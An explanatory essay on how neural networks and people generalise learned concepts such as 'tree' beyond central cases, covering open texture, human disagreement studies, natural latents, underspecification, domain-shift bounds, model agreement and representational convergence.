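# How neural networks generalise learned concepts beyond their central cases

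## What a learned concept is, and which cases lie away from its centre

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many such tasks involve sorting, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a tree, a sentence is true, or a request is harmful. The network learns from a limited set of examples, most of them ordinary, and people then use it on inputs that were not in that set. Generalisation is how it handles those new inputs.

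An oak in a field is clearly a tree. A sapling probably is too, though its stem may be no thicker than a pencil. Whether a log still counts as a tree depends on how much being alive and rooted matters. A petrified trunk has the shape and history of a tree, but minerals have replaced its wood. A plastic Christmas tree was never alive, yet people readily call it a tree. Someone who had learned the word "tree" only from oaks could judge by an object's shape, whether it is alive, whether it is made of wood, or where it came from. Each of these rules fits every oak, but they give different answers about the other four objects.

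A concept here is whatever a learner uses to separate the cases that fall under a word from those that do not. Its extension is the set of all cases to which the learner would apply it, including cases the learner has never met. Philosophers contrast the extension with the intension, the properties a thing must have for the concept to apply. One can define a tree by listing conditions, such as having a stem, growing roots and consisting of wood, but Freiesleben (2023) points out in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that such a list depends on more basic concepts. For example, one must already know whether a plastic pole counts as a stem. Comparing extensions avoids the need for these further definitions. Two learners share a concept to the extent that they sort the same cases the same way, whatever reasons either might give.

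The extension also differs from the internal state that represents the concept. When a network processes a photograph, each of its units takes on a numerical value, called its activation. Freiesleben sets two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must become active when the network processes instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. Two networks could meet both conditions with quite different parts and still classify every photograph the same way. Their internal states could also be similar for oaks even though they classify the Christmas tree differently. Similar internal states are therefore evidence of similar extensions, but not proof.

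### Borderline, novel and extreme cases

The oak is a central case because it is a typical member of the concept, it is common in the training data, and people rarely dispute that it belongs. A case can lie away from the centre by being atypical, rare in the training data, or disputed, and these three are easy to confuse.

A borderline case lies between a concept and its neighbours, and competent judges disagree about how to classify it. For example, a hazel with several stems, twice the height of a person, falls between a tree and a shrub. Learning more about the hazel does not help much, because there is no rule for deciding between the two. Anyone who needs a rule can supply one, for instance by counting everything above five metres as a tree.

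A case is novel if the training data contained nothing of its kind, so novelty depends on what the network was trained on. A plastic Christmas tree is novel to a network trained on photographs of forests, but not to one trained on photographs of living rooms. Novel cases are not always difficult. A baobab is plainly a tree, even though it is novel to a network that has seen only European species.

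Some novel cases would be hard to classify even if the concept had been defined more carefully beforehand. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility open texture. According to Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts about the world determine whether the word applies. "Mother" is a standard example. For a long time, the same woman normally produced the egg, carried the child and raised it. Technology now allows these to be different women, and past usage does not determine which of them is the real mother.

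Even mathematics has such cases. Geometers had studied polyhedra since antiquity when Euler conjectured that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces is always 2. The formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame. In Imre Lakatos's reconstruction of the history, which Shapiro retells, one response was to deny that the frame was a real polyhedron, and another was to accept it as one and look for a more general theorem. Mathematicians' earlier use of the word "polyhedron" ruled out neither choice.

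Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote Waismann's reason for distinguishing open texture from ordinary vagueness: "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." A rule can fix the height at which a man counts as tall, but nobody can write a rule in advance for a case they have not imagined, such as Waismann's cat that later grows to a gigantic size. Shapiro concedes that the definition of open texture may also include borderline cases. To tell the two apart, he relies on the fact that open-texture cases typically arise unexpectedly.

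An extreme case is one selected for scoring as high as possible on a learned concept. Most classifiers produce a numerical score, not just a yes or no. Suppose an engineer searches millions of images for the one with the highest "tree" score, or adjusts an image's pixels step by step to raise its score. The resulting image could be filled with bark and leaves and look nothing like an oak, if those textures raised the score in training and no training example showed too much of them.

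Disagreement between networks means something different in each of these cases. Two networks might disagree about the hazel, as two people might. If they disagree about the baobab, one of them is wrong. There may be no right answer for the petrified trunk, though anyone relying on the networks would still want to know which answer to expect. The extreme case is more worrying because searching for a high score favours errors that inflate the score, so a flaw too rare to matter in ordinary use can decide the outcome.

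### How a network comes to have a concept

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. During training, the network is given an example, such as a photograph labelled "tree", and a formula called the loss function measures how far its answer is from the label. A learning algorithm called gradient descent then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mostly by predicting the next word in a large body of text, so they pick up "tree" from how people use the word and, like the image network, do so without a programmer defining it.

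The weights usually start at random values, and the algorithm usually goes through the examples in random order. A seed is the number that fixes these choices. Two training runs that differ only in their seed produce networks with different weights from the same evidence about trees. Researchers find seeds useful because any difference in how the two networks sort cases must come from chance in training and not from the data. Freiesleben notes that the success of the search for good weights depends a good deal on the starting weights and the architecture (the arrangement of units and connections).

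Researchers usually test a network on in-distribution examples, which come from the same source as the training data but were held back from training. Out-of-distribution examples come from a different source, such as woodcuts or satellite images for a network trained on holiday photographs. A high in-distribution score is good evidence that this network will handle other holiday photographs, but rather weak evidence about how it will handle things they seldom contain. The distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples is separate from the one between central and non-central cases, because it depends only on where the data came from. A holiday photograph can easily include a non-central case, such as a shrubby hazel.

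Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network on a smaller dataset. A company might take a general language model and train it on a few thousand examples of good customer service. Many concepts depend on the same weights, so changing the weights to fit the new examples can also change how the model sorts cases that the examples don't cover.

### How far people agree

Disagreement between networks is hard to interpret without knowing how far people agree. For the classic measurements, reported in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked 209 students to rate 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including fruit, bird, furniture and weapon. The scale ran from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor fit or a non-member. When Rosch split the students randomly into two halves, the average ratings of the halves correlated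 at 0.97 or higher. Students agreed most about the best examples. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of them gave the best example a 1. These results were evidence against the older view that categories are sharply bounded sets whose members all belong equally. Rosch and Mervis proposed instead that members of a category are related by family resemblance, and that the most typical members share the most attributes with the others.

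The 0.97 compares averages over about a hundred people each, and averaging hides individual differences. Hampton and Passanisi (2016), in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, cite later work by Lawrence Barsalou in which the typicality ratings of two individuals correlated at only 0.3 to 0.6, against roughly 0.8 for one person's ratings on two occasions. In their own first study, 20 students in Sicily rated items in six categories twice, two weeks apart. The correlations were 0.37 between people and 0.62 within a person, though they chose items of middling typicality, which lowers agreement. The students also rated how important various features were to each category. Pairs of students who rated the items alike were no more likely than other pairs to rate the features alike. So even in people, the features someone calls important are a poor guide to how that person's judgments of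 cases will differ from someone else's.

Typicality comes in degrees, but category membership could still be all-or-nothing. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, tested this by asking 30 students, in each of two sessions, whether 540 items each belonged to the category named beside it. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed with one another about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions.

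Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed these data. For 324 of the 482 items, about two-thirds, between 5% and 95% of the students had accepted the item as a category member. The lists deliberately included many doubtful items, so this figure does not estimate how often everyday objects are borderline. Typicality predicted acceptance well, with a correlation of 0.89, but there were exceptions. Fewer students accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish than the typicality ratings predicted, and more accepted tomatoes as fruit. Hampton's explanation is that people rely more on appearance when judging typicality and more on an object's underlying nature when judging membership.

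People also disagree about novel cases. Hampton describes an earlier experiment in which participants considered a fruit that grew on an orange tree but, because of special growing conditions, looked and tasted like a lemon. Only a third judged it to be really an orange. About the same share said that the offspring of two zebras was still a zebra after an experimental diet had turned it into something just like a horse.

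In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count how many versions of a common concept exist among people. They recruited 1,799 people online, half for a set of ten animals and half for ten American politicians. Each person got one target word and 36 pairs of other items, and answered questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question came up twice. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. Random guessing between two options would also produce 50% agreement, but people who were guessing would repeat their own answers only half the time. The 88% therefore shows that the answers were stable and the differences between people were real.

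Marti and colleagues then used a statistical model that groups people with similar answers, starts with a preference for few groups and allows for the measured inconsistency. They found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians, in samples of about a hundred people per word. They also applied a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, and concluded that at least ten to thirty variants exist for even common nouns. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, gave similar counts. Most participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful.

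People did not notice the variation. When asked how many others would give the same answer, they guessed about two-thirds almost regardless of the true figure, even when practically nobody shared their view. Their guesses rose only when actual agreement was above roughly 80%.

The study shows that what people associate with a common word varies more than they suppose. But its numbers describe only similarity and features. Nobody was asked to sort animals into categories, for example by saying whether a penguin is a bird, and people from different groups might well have given the same answers.

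People seem able to converse even when their concepts differ. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, argue that speakers can coordinate without conceptual agreement, so long as their concepts are compatible. They borrow the example of two people who tell each other they have a dog at home, one of whom has only ever met dogs the size of a chihuahua and the other only large working dogs. The two understand each other perfectly well. Kabbach and Herbelot tested the idea with models that represent each word by the words that appear near it, with different models built from very different collections of text. Two models could be aligned through closely matching components, but also through nearly unrelated ones, provided the components did not conflict. This is modest support, because the models stand in for speakers and no one in the study holds a conversation. The argument relies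 more on the dog example, which also shows that the owners may misunderstand each other once the size of the dog matters.

This leaves three questions about neural networks. The first is whether separately trained networks agree on a core set of cases for a concept, which researchers dispute even for "tree". The second is how much the networks differ on borderline, novel and extreme cases. The third is whether those differences change what large models do with unfamiliar inputs or mostly go unnoticed.

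## Theoretical reasons to expect a shared core and an unsettled boundary

Part of the dispute over "tree" is the theoretical question of whether two learners that predict the same world equally well must have matching concepts. A reason to doubt this, popularised by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, is that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and still have radically different internal structures. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from that problem and proves that, under certain conditions, the concepts do have to match, in the sense that anyone who has one learner's concept can work out the other's.

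### When one learner's concept fixes another's

In this setting, two learners, Alice and Bob, observe the same environment. Each builds a probabilistic model of it, and the two models give the same probabilities to some set of observations. The models may still contain different latent variables, which are quantities that explain the observations but are not directly observed. For someone who sees only pixels, the presence of a tree would be a latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell write Λ (capital lambda) for a latent variable and split the observations into parts, X₁ and X₂, which could be two patches of one photograph. Their argument relies mainly on two conditions on Λ.

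The condition they call mediation is

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Once an observer knows Λ, seeing one part doesn't help them predict the other. For example, many sixes in the first hundred rolls of a loaded die should make an observer expect more sixes in the next hundred, but only if they don't already know the die's bias.

The other condition, redundancy, is

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂. An observer can work out Λ from either part alone, much as one can tell the colour of a bicycle from any small patch of its frame. A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to being one. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk reveal almost nothing about the molecules in a distant chunk.

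The main theorem is that if a latent Λ meets the mediation condition and a latent Λ′ meets the redundancy condition, then Λ determines Λ′. Redundancy means that an observer can read Λ′ off either part, so the two parts share all the information about Λ′. Mediation means that any information the parts share goes through Λ, so Λ must contain the information about Λ′ too.

Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies the mediation condition, meaning that it fully explains the dependence between X₁ and X₂. Then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, however strange the rest of Bob's model is. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent is a function of the other, so the two are relabellings of each other.

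Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent, which trivially satisfies mediation because knowing X₁ leaves nothing more to learn about it. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if it can be read from X₁ alone. Bob could also choose X₂, so Alice's latent must satisfy the redundancy condition, which requires that it can be read from either variable alone.

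Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one requires some quantity that both parts fix with certainty and that accounts for everything they have in common. People's heights and weights go together, but no interesting quantity follows exactly from height alone and also from weight alone. Most useful cases are approximate, so the theorem needs a version that tolerates error. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits, and each part leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′, then

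H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

So small failures of the conditions cause only small failures of translation.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone flips the coin in two batches of 1,000 and records the median of each batch, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The median satisfies redundancy only approximately, because the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The theorem therefore implies that the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

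Almost all of the 0.058 bits comes from coins whose bias is within 0.03 of one half. A thousand flips pin down the bias to within roughly 0.03, so only these coins leave real doubt. They make up about 6% of all coins, and each contributes up to a full bit. Two people who learned the concept "coin that favours heads" from separate batches of flips would disagree on about 2% of coins overall, but on about half of the perfectly fair ones. If they were then given only fair coins, they would agree no more often than chance, although their methods had not changed. The entropy in the theorem is an average over a distribution of cases, so it can be tiny even when the uncertainty about a borderline case is at its maximum.

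Concepts based on the same latent can still cover different cases. For example, two people can agree on the temperature of every room in a house and still disagree about which rooms are hot. Wentworth and Lorell accept the related point that people who want to communicate must still find out which words refer to which latents. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already predict the same observations. Two networks trained on different photographs meet that assumption only roughly, and probably least well for the kinds of object that appear in only one of the collections.

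### The argument about "tree"

Some years before the theorem, Wentworth (2020) made the case informally in *Alignment By Default*, using trees as his model of how a concept is learned. His wider subject was alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, and he asked whether a network trained only to predict data might also learn a usable concept of human values.

Wentworth's argument starts from the fact that most details of a tree, such as the position of each molecule and the pattern of the bark, matter up close but have no predictable effect on anything far away, because noise soon drowns out their influence. A small amount of information, including that the thing is a tree, remains useful at a distance. A predictor with limited capacity does well to keep that summary, which Wentworth calls a natural abstraction, and drop the rest. As evidence, he points out that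 networks with various designs and training sets contain a single neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees.

One commenter under the post mostly agreed but thought that the patterns depend on the learner as well as the world. Brains and image networks both favour patterns that recur and occupy one region of space, so both learn "tree" rather than "head or thumb but not any other body part". People can form the head-or-thumb concept if asked, so the commenter considered naturalness a matter of degree.

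Another commenter proposed instead that "tree" is a natural concept because many simple definitions, such as "tall green things" and "lifeforms that are more than 10% cellulose", pick out nearly the same objects. Wentworth replied that natural abstractions don't quite work that way. Many objects, including logs, saplings, petrified trees and bushes, are sort of trees and sort of not, he wrote, but the category itself is precise. He compared it to a Gaussian cluster, a bell-shaped cloud of data points. Individual points are noisy and some lie between clusters, but the cluster's mean and variance are exact numbers.

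The critic conceded that, given enough data from a mixture of Gaussian clouds, a learner can recover each cloud to any desired accuracy. Other shapes lack this property. If data points evenly fill an L made of three equal squares, a learner that assumes they come from two rectangles can assign the corner square to either the upright or the foot. Both divisions fit the data perfectly. Two learners that chose differently would assign a third of the points to different rectangles, and no amount of further data from the same L would show which division was correct.

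The critic then predicted that the neurons standing for "tree" in two networks trained on different datasets, ideally with different architectures, would often differ significantly in their responses to things that are only partly like trees. The critic expected the responses to logs, saplings, petrified trees and plastic Christmas trees to depend on the training data, the architecture and possibly the random seed.

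More data would settle the boundary in the tree and shrub example, but not in the L-shape example. Suppose trees and shrubs form two Gaussian clusters, each with a spread of one unit along some measurement, and a learner puts the dividing line halfway between its estimates of the two centres. With 100 examples of each, the line will typically be about 0.07 units from the correct place. With 10,000 of each, the error falls to about 0.007. Two learners would then agree about nearly every plant, including which ones were doubtful. In the L-shape example, the learners disagree about a whole square rather than a thin strip at the edge, and both could be entirely confident about it. Wentworth's reply is therefore a good answer to the complaint that fuzzy edges make a concept imprecise, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the same data can support two precise concepts.

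A later objector accepted the cluster picture but questioned why the edges should be harmless. The centre, scale and shape of a learned cluster vary a little with the training data. That hardly changes the cluster as a whole, but the boundary region is large, and any decision based on the concept has to draw a line through it somewhere. Different training data would have put some of those lines elsewhere. People misunderstand one another in a similar way when their clusters have slightly different shapes. The objector suspected that most of the risk of misalignment lies in the boundary region, where cases are hardest to learn from data or to test.

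The objector also suspected, without an argument, that high dimensions make the problem worse, and simple arithmetic gives this some support. If a learner estimates the centre of a cluster from 100 examples and measures only one property, the estimate misses by about a tenth of the cluster's spread. If it measures 100 independent properties, the errors add up, and the estimated centre lies about one full spread from the true centre. Whether such an error moves many cases across the boundary depends on its direction. The claim that most of the danger lies at the boundary also requires that systems meet boundary cases often or make important decisions about them.

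Wentworth was more confident about some concepts than others. He put the chance that predictive training yields a simple internal representation of human values at about 70%. In the comments, he said he was fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He was much less confident about the values themselves, which vary more across cultures than the category of trees does.

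### Many rules with the same score

The critic's prediction is about networks that differ in training data and architecture, and perhaps in seed. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied how much trained models can differ when the data stay the same. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out, in-distribution examples. The procedure selects only for that performance, so an arbitrary choice such as the seed can determine which predictor it returns.

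Underspecification differs from a more familiar problem, in which a misleading cue improves performance on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they suspected. Using the ink improves performance on those photographs, so all networks trained well on them should fail in the same way when the ink is missing. With underspecification, networks with the same training fail in different ways. To tell the two problems apart, a researcher can train the same network with several random seeds and test all the copies on unusual inputs. The training data probably contain a misleading cue if every copy does equally badly, whereas differences between the copies show that the data did not determine how the network should treat those inputs.

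A model of an epidemic makes the logic especially clear because it has only two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can be used to estimate only this difference. Growth of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 equally well. Yet the epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once with the first pair of values, and less than 5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs that fitted the early data identically but produced peaks orders of magnitude apart. Which pair the fitting procedure returned depended on the starting value of D.

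They also analysed a simplified neural network mathematically. Its one hidden layer keeps its random starting weights, and training changes only the weights after it. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, two such networks with different random weights have indistinguishable errors in-distribution, although their predictions differ nearly as much as that level of error allows. For any one network, there is a small shift, the same for every input, that can triple its error and leave the other network almost unaffected. This is a worst case, because finding the shift requires knowing the network's weights, and a change of hospital or camera is unlikely to produce it.

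D'Amour and colleagues' genetic example involves a more natural change. A polygenic risk score adds up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Neighbouring variants tend to occur together, so a score can include any one variant from a cluster with little effect on its accuracy. They built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants, using data mostly from British people. The scores were about equally accurate for other British people, but their accuracy varied far more for people the study classed as non-British. A score's rank in one group barely predicted its rank in the other (correlation 0.135).

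D'Amour and colleagues varied the choice of variants in these scores by hand, but for neural networks they changed only the random seed. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the large photograph collection ImageNet. Accuracy on held-out photographs was 75.9%, give or take 0.11 points, so the 50 would look interchangeable on an ordinary test. They ran experiments of this kind in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, and found underspecification in every area. A few dozen retrained copies sample only some of the predictors that would pass the ordinary test, so the variation the researchers found is a conservative estimate.

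### Two learners and two cues

We can quantify a shared core and an unsettled boundary with just two correlated cues. Let x be a plant's height and y its woodiness, each rescaled to follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let their correlation be 0.9. One learner calls a plant a tree if x is above zero, and the other if y is above zero.

The two learners agree on

1 − arccos(0.9)/π = 85.6%

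of plants. The formula comes from geometry. Rescale the cloud of plants until it is round, and the lines x = 0 and y = 0 cross at an angle of arccos(0.9), or about 26 degrees. The learners disagree inside the two wedges between the lines, which cover 14.4% of the cloud.

The disagreements are concentrated near x = 0, where x is a plant's height. Given x, woodiness y has a mean of 0.9x and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44, so the chance that y has the opposite sign from x falls steeply as x moves away from zero.

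| Height x | Chance of disagreement at correlation 0.9 | Chance of disagreement at correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 50% |
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.002% | 50% |

At x = 2, the learners disagree on about 2 in 100,000 plants. Plants with heights between −0.5 and 0.5 make up 38% of the total but account for 84% of the disagreements. A researcher who tested the learners on ordinary plants would find a large shared core and disagreement near the boundary, much as one would expect from the cluster picture.

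The last column shows what happens if the learners move to a place where height and woodiness are unrelated, such as a garden centre that sells tall plastic palms and woody dwarf shrubs. Each cue keeps the same bell curve as before, so neither looks unusual by itself, but agreement falls to 50% at every height. This includes plants at x = 2, which were in the shared core only because tall plants had also been woody. Two learners can therefore disagree about novel cases even when both are far from their own boundaries.

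Statisticians have a general bound on the damage that such a move can do. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on data from one source can be expected to work on a target with a different distribution. For any rule h in a class H of possible rules, the bound is

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + sampling term + λ.

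The source error is how often h is wrong on data like the training data. The quantity ½d measures how far the source and target differ. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. Estimating it requires only unlabelled examples from both settings. The sampling term accounts for estimating the gap from limited data, and it shrinks as the samples grow. The term λ (unrelated to the capital Λ above) is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single rule in H achieves. If λ is large, no single rule in H works well on both, perhaps because people apply the word differently in the two settings.

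In the plant example, suppose H contains only the height rule and the wood rule, and people actually label plants by height. The two rules disagree on 14.4% of plants at the source and 50% at the target, so ½d is 35.6 points. The height rule is perfect in both places, so λ is zero. With unlimited samples, the bound for the wood rule is 14.4 + 35.6 = 50%, which is exactly its error in the garden centre. The bound for the height rule is 35.6%, although its true error there is zero, so a large bound means that a rule may fail at the target but does not prove that it will.

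The value also depends on how many rules H contains. If H includes every rule that combines height and woodiness by a straight line through the origin, some pair of rules disagrees even more after the move, and ½d rises to about 43 points. Large neural networks can represent many more rules, including pairs that agree on almost everything at the source and almost nothing at the target, so the bound can exceed 100% and become uninformative. Ben-David and colleagues still identify the increase in disagreement between plausible rules, from source to target, as what matters for a learned concept.

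### When separately trained networks must agree

In-distribution, stronger guarantees are available. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, consider two models, f₁ and f₂, that output a number such as a "tree" score. They define the disagreement D as the average of (f₁ − f₂)² over the training distribution. Their method rests on an identity about a third, imaginary model f̄ whose output is always halfway between the other two:

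D = 2 × (error of f₁ + error of f₂ − 2 × error of f̄),

where error means the average squared distance from the correct answer. For example, if the correct score is 1 and the two models output 0.9 and 0.5, their errors are 0.01 and 0.25. The halfway output is 0.7, with an error of 0.09. The formula gives 2 × (0.26 − 0.18) = 0.16, which is indeed the square of the gap of 0.4.

It follows that whenever two models disagree a lot, averaging them produces a better model. Two networks with n units each can sit side by side inside a network with 2n units that outputs their average. If networks of twice the size can hardly do better, the original two cannot have disagreed much. In symbols,

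D ≤ 4 × (R_n − R_2n + ε),

where R_n is the lowest error that any network with n units can reach, R_2n is the same for 2n units, and ε is the most by which either trained network falls short of R_n. The networks do not have to be accurate. If both are poor and doubling their size would not help, they still have to agree. Nor do their weights have to be similar.

Eaton and colleagues suggest that a developer train models of increasing size, plot their error, and choose a size at which the curve is nearly flat. If errors lie between 0 and 1, the curve must be flat to within any chosen amount α at some size no larger than 2^(1/α). For α = 0.01, that limit is 2^100, far larger than any possible network. In practice, the guarantee relies on the observation that error curves flatten at much smaller sizes.

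Even a small bound on D allows large disagreements about individual cases. Suppose doubling the size would lower the error by 0.001, and both networks are within 0.001 of the best error for their size. Then D is at most 0.008, which still allows one network to score 0 and the other 1 on 0.8% of all cases. If petrified trunks and plastic trees together make up less than 0.8% of the training data, the bound doesn't limit how differently the networks score them. Near the boundary, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 for the same plant add very little to D but fall on opposite sides of a 0.5 threshold.

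In the plant example, let each learner score a plant 1 for "tree" and 0 otherwise. D is then 0.144, and averaging the two scores gives an error 0.036 below the average of the learners' own errors. A training procedure that comes close to the best network of a sufficient size would achieve that improvement, so large networks should not remain split between a pure height rule and a pure wood rule. But if the training data leaves out the 14.4% of plants for which the cues conflict, both rules fit every remaining example, D is zero, and no in-distribution test can tell the learners apart, even though they still disagree on half the plants in the garden centre.

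### Why the top cases differ

Tall, woody plants at the far end of the cloud seem safe, since both learners call nearly all of them trees. But people often want a learner to pick the best example, and agreeing on which plants are trees is not enough for that.

Among 1,000 plants at correlation 0.9, the tallest has a height of about 3.2 on average. Its expected woodiness is 0.9 times that, or about 2.9. Many other plants are nearly as tall, and any of them may be woodier, so the tallest plant is also the woodiest only about 37% of the time. Among a million plants, the figure falls to roughly 20%. The tallest then has a height of about 4.9 and an expected woodiness of about 4.4, a level that about six in a million plants exceed. So the more cases a search covers, the less likely the two learners are to choose the same top plant. Each learner would still rate the other's choice very highly,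 because the expected value of one trait remains 0.9 times the value of the other, even at the extremes.

*The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, an essay about concepts by the blogger Scott Alexander (2018), starts from this effect. Alexander credits an earlier post by a writer called Thrasymachus, who explained why the person with the strongest grip usually doesn't have the strongest arms, even though grip strength and arm strength are correlated. Happiness surveys have a similar pattern. Scandinavian countries come top when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report positive emotions, and African countries when people rate how meaningful their lives are.

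Alexander suggests that people learn "happy" from easy contrasts, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. These examples don't determine whether the word refers to satisfaction with life or to positive emotion. He imagines two people who have learned slightly different versions of the concept. One scores Finland 5 and Costa Rica 4, and the other scores Costa Rica 5 and Finland 4.5. Both would say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. If they gave the same answer to 99.9% of such questions, they might never discover that their concepts differed. This resembles the finding by Marti and colleagues that people overestimate how many others share their answers, although Alexander offers only a thought experiment.

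He then applies the idea to morality. In ordinary life, utilitarian, religious and rule-based moral systems mostly lead to the same conclusions, for example that stealing from the poor is wrong. Taken to extremes, they lead to wildly different worlds. Alexander doubts that his grip-strength metaphor fits here, because the person with the strongest grip still has strong arms, whereas a universe optimised for one moral system might be abominable by the standards of another. He prefers to compare moral systems to San Francisco Bay Area train lines that share a route through the middle of the map and then run to opposite ends.

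In the plant example, the two metaphors differ in whether the correlation between height and woodiness changes. Coming apart at the tails requires no change, since even with a correlation of 0.9 the tallest plant may not be the woodiest, though choosing it loses little woodiness. The train map requires the correlation to disappear or reverse once the search moves beyond familiar cases, so a plant chosen for extreme height could have any level of woodiness, or reliably very little. The correlation within the training data cannot show whether it will hold, disappear or reverse outside that data, and much of the disagreement over whether small errors in learned values would be disastrous depends on which happens.

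In both metaphors, the learners also use the same cues and differ only in how much weight they give each. A commenter under the essay thought the problem might be worse, and quoted an older puzzle about a robot that represents the world as a grid of coloured cells and tries to eliminate the blue ones. The real world has no such cells, so it is unclear what the robot's goal would mean there. Two networks could likewise respond to different features of the same photographs. A researcher would then have to identify the features each one uses before predicting where their versions of "tree" will diverge.

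## Comparing the same concept inside different networks

Researchers record two networks' activations and compare them to find out which features the networks respond to. They can't simply match units one by one, because the networks may have different numbers of units. Even networks with the same design may have similar units in different places if they were trained with different random seeds. Most methods therefore compare how each network's activations for different inputs relate to each other. For example, if one network produces similar activations for an oak and a beech but very different ones for a car, researchers can check whether another network does too, without matching units between the two.

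### Counting shared neighbours

A network's representation of a photograph is the list of activations that the photograph produces, usually at a single layer. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, so it makes sense to ask which photographs lie close together. To compare networks A and B on n photographs, choose a small number k. Let N_A(i) be the k photographs closest to photograph i in network A, and N_B(i) the k closest in network B. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is

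S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where the vertical bars count the photographs that appear on both lists, and the sum runs over all n photographs. If an oak's ten nearest neighbours in A and its ten nearest in B have six photographs in common, the oak scores 0.6, and S is the average of such scores. Two unrelated networks would score about k/(n − 1) by chance, or roughly 0.01 for ten neighbours among a thousand photographs. The measure even works for an image network and a language model, provided that each picture has a caption for the language model to process.

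*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to support the claim that networks with different training data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's idea that the things people see are shadows of ideal forms. The test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, with k = 10. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the image networks, although no one had trained the two kinds of network together. If the claim held for the whole of a concept, separately trained networks should eventually represent petrified trunks similarly, as well as oaks.

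### How much of the convergence is real

Part of the apparent convergence came from the size of the networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some similarity scores rise with the number of units even when the activations are random numbers. The problem mainly affects measures that compare the whole arrangement of points, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), and it grows with the ratio of units to inputs, which reached eight in the original test. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score.

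To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, and repeated the comparison many times. They counted only the similarity above a level that shuffled data would rarely reach. This correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are close to each other but not on how close they are.

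In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They joined all the points in each representation with the shortest set of links that connects everything, then counted the links that two representations shared. Across 204 pairs of networks, this measure of overall layout correlated almost perfectly with the neighbour score (0.968). Agreement dropped when they also required the distances to match. At a setting where a 10% mismatch in distance removes about 60% of the credit for a shared neighbour, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value. The advantage of larger models also shrank, which is more informative because a stricter test is bound to lower the score.

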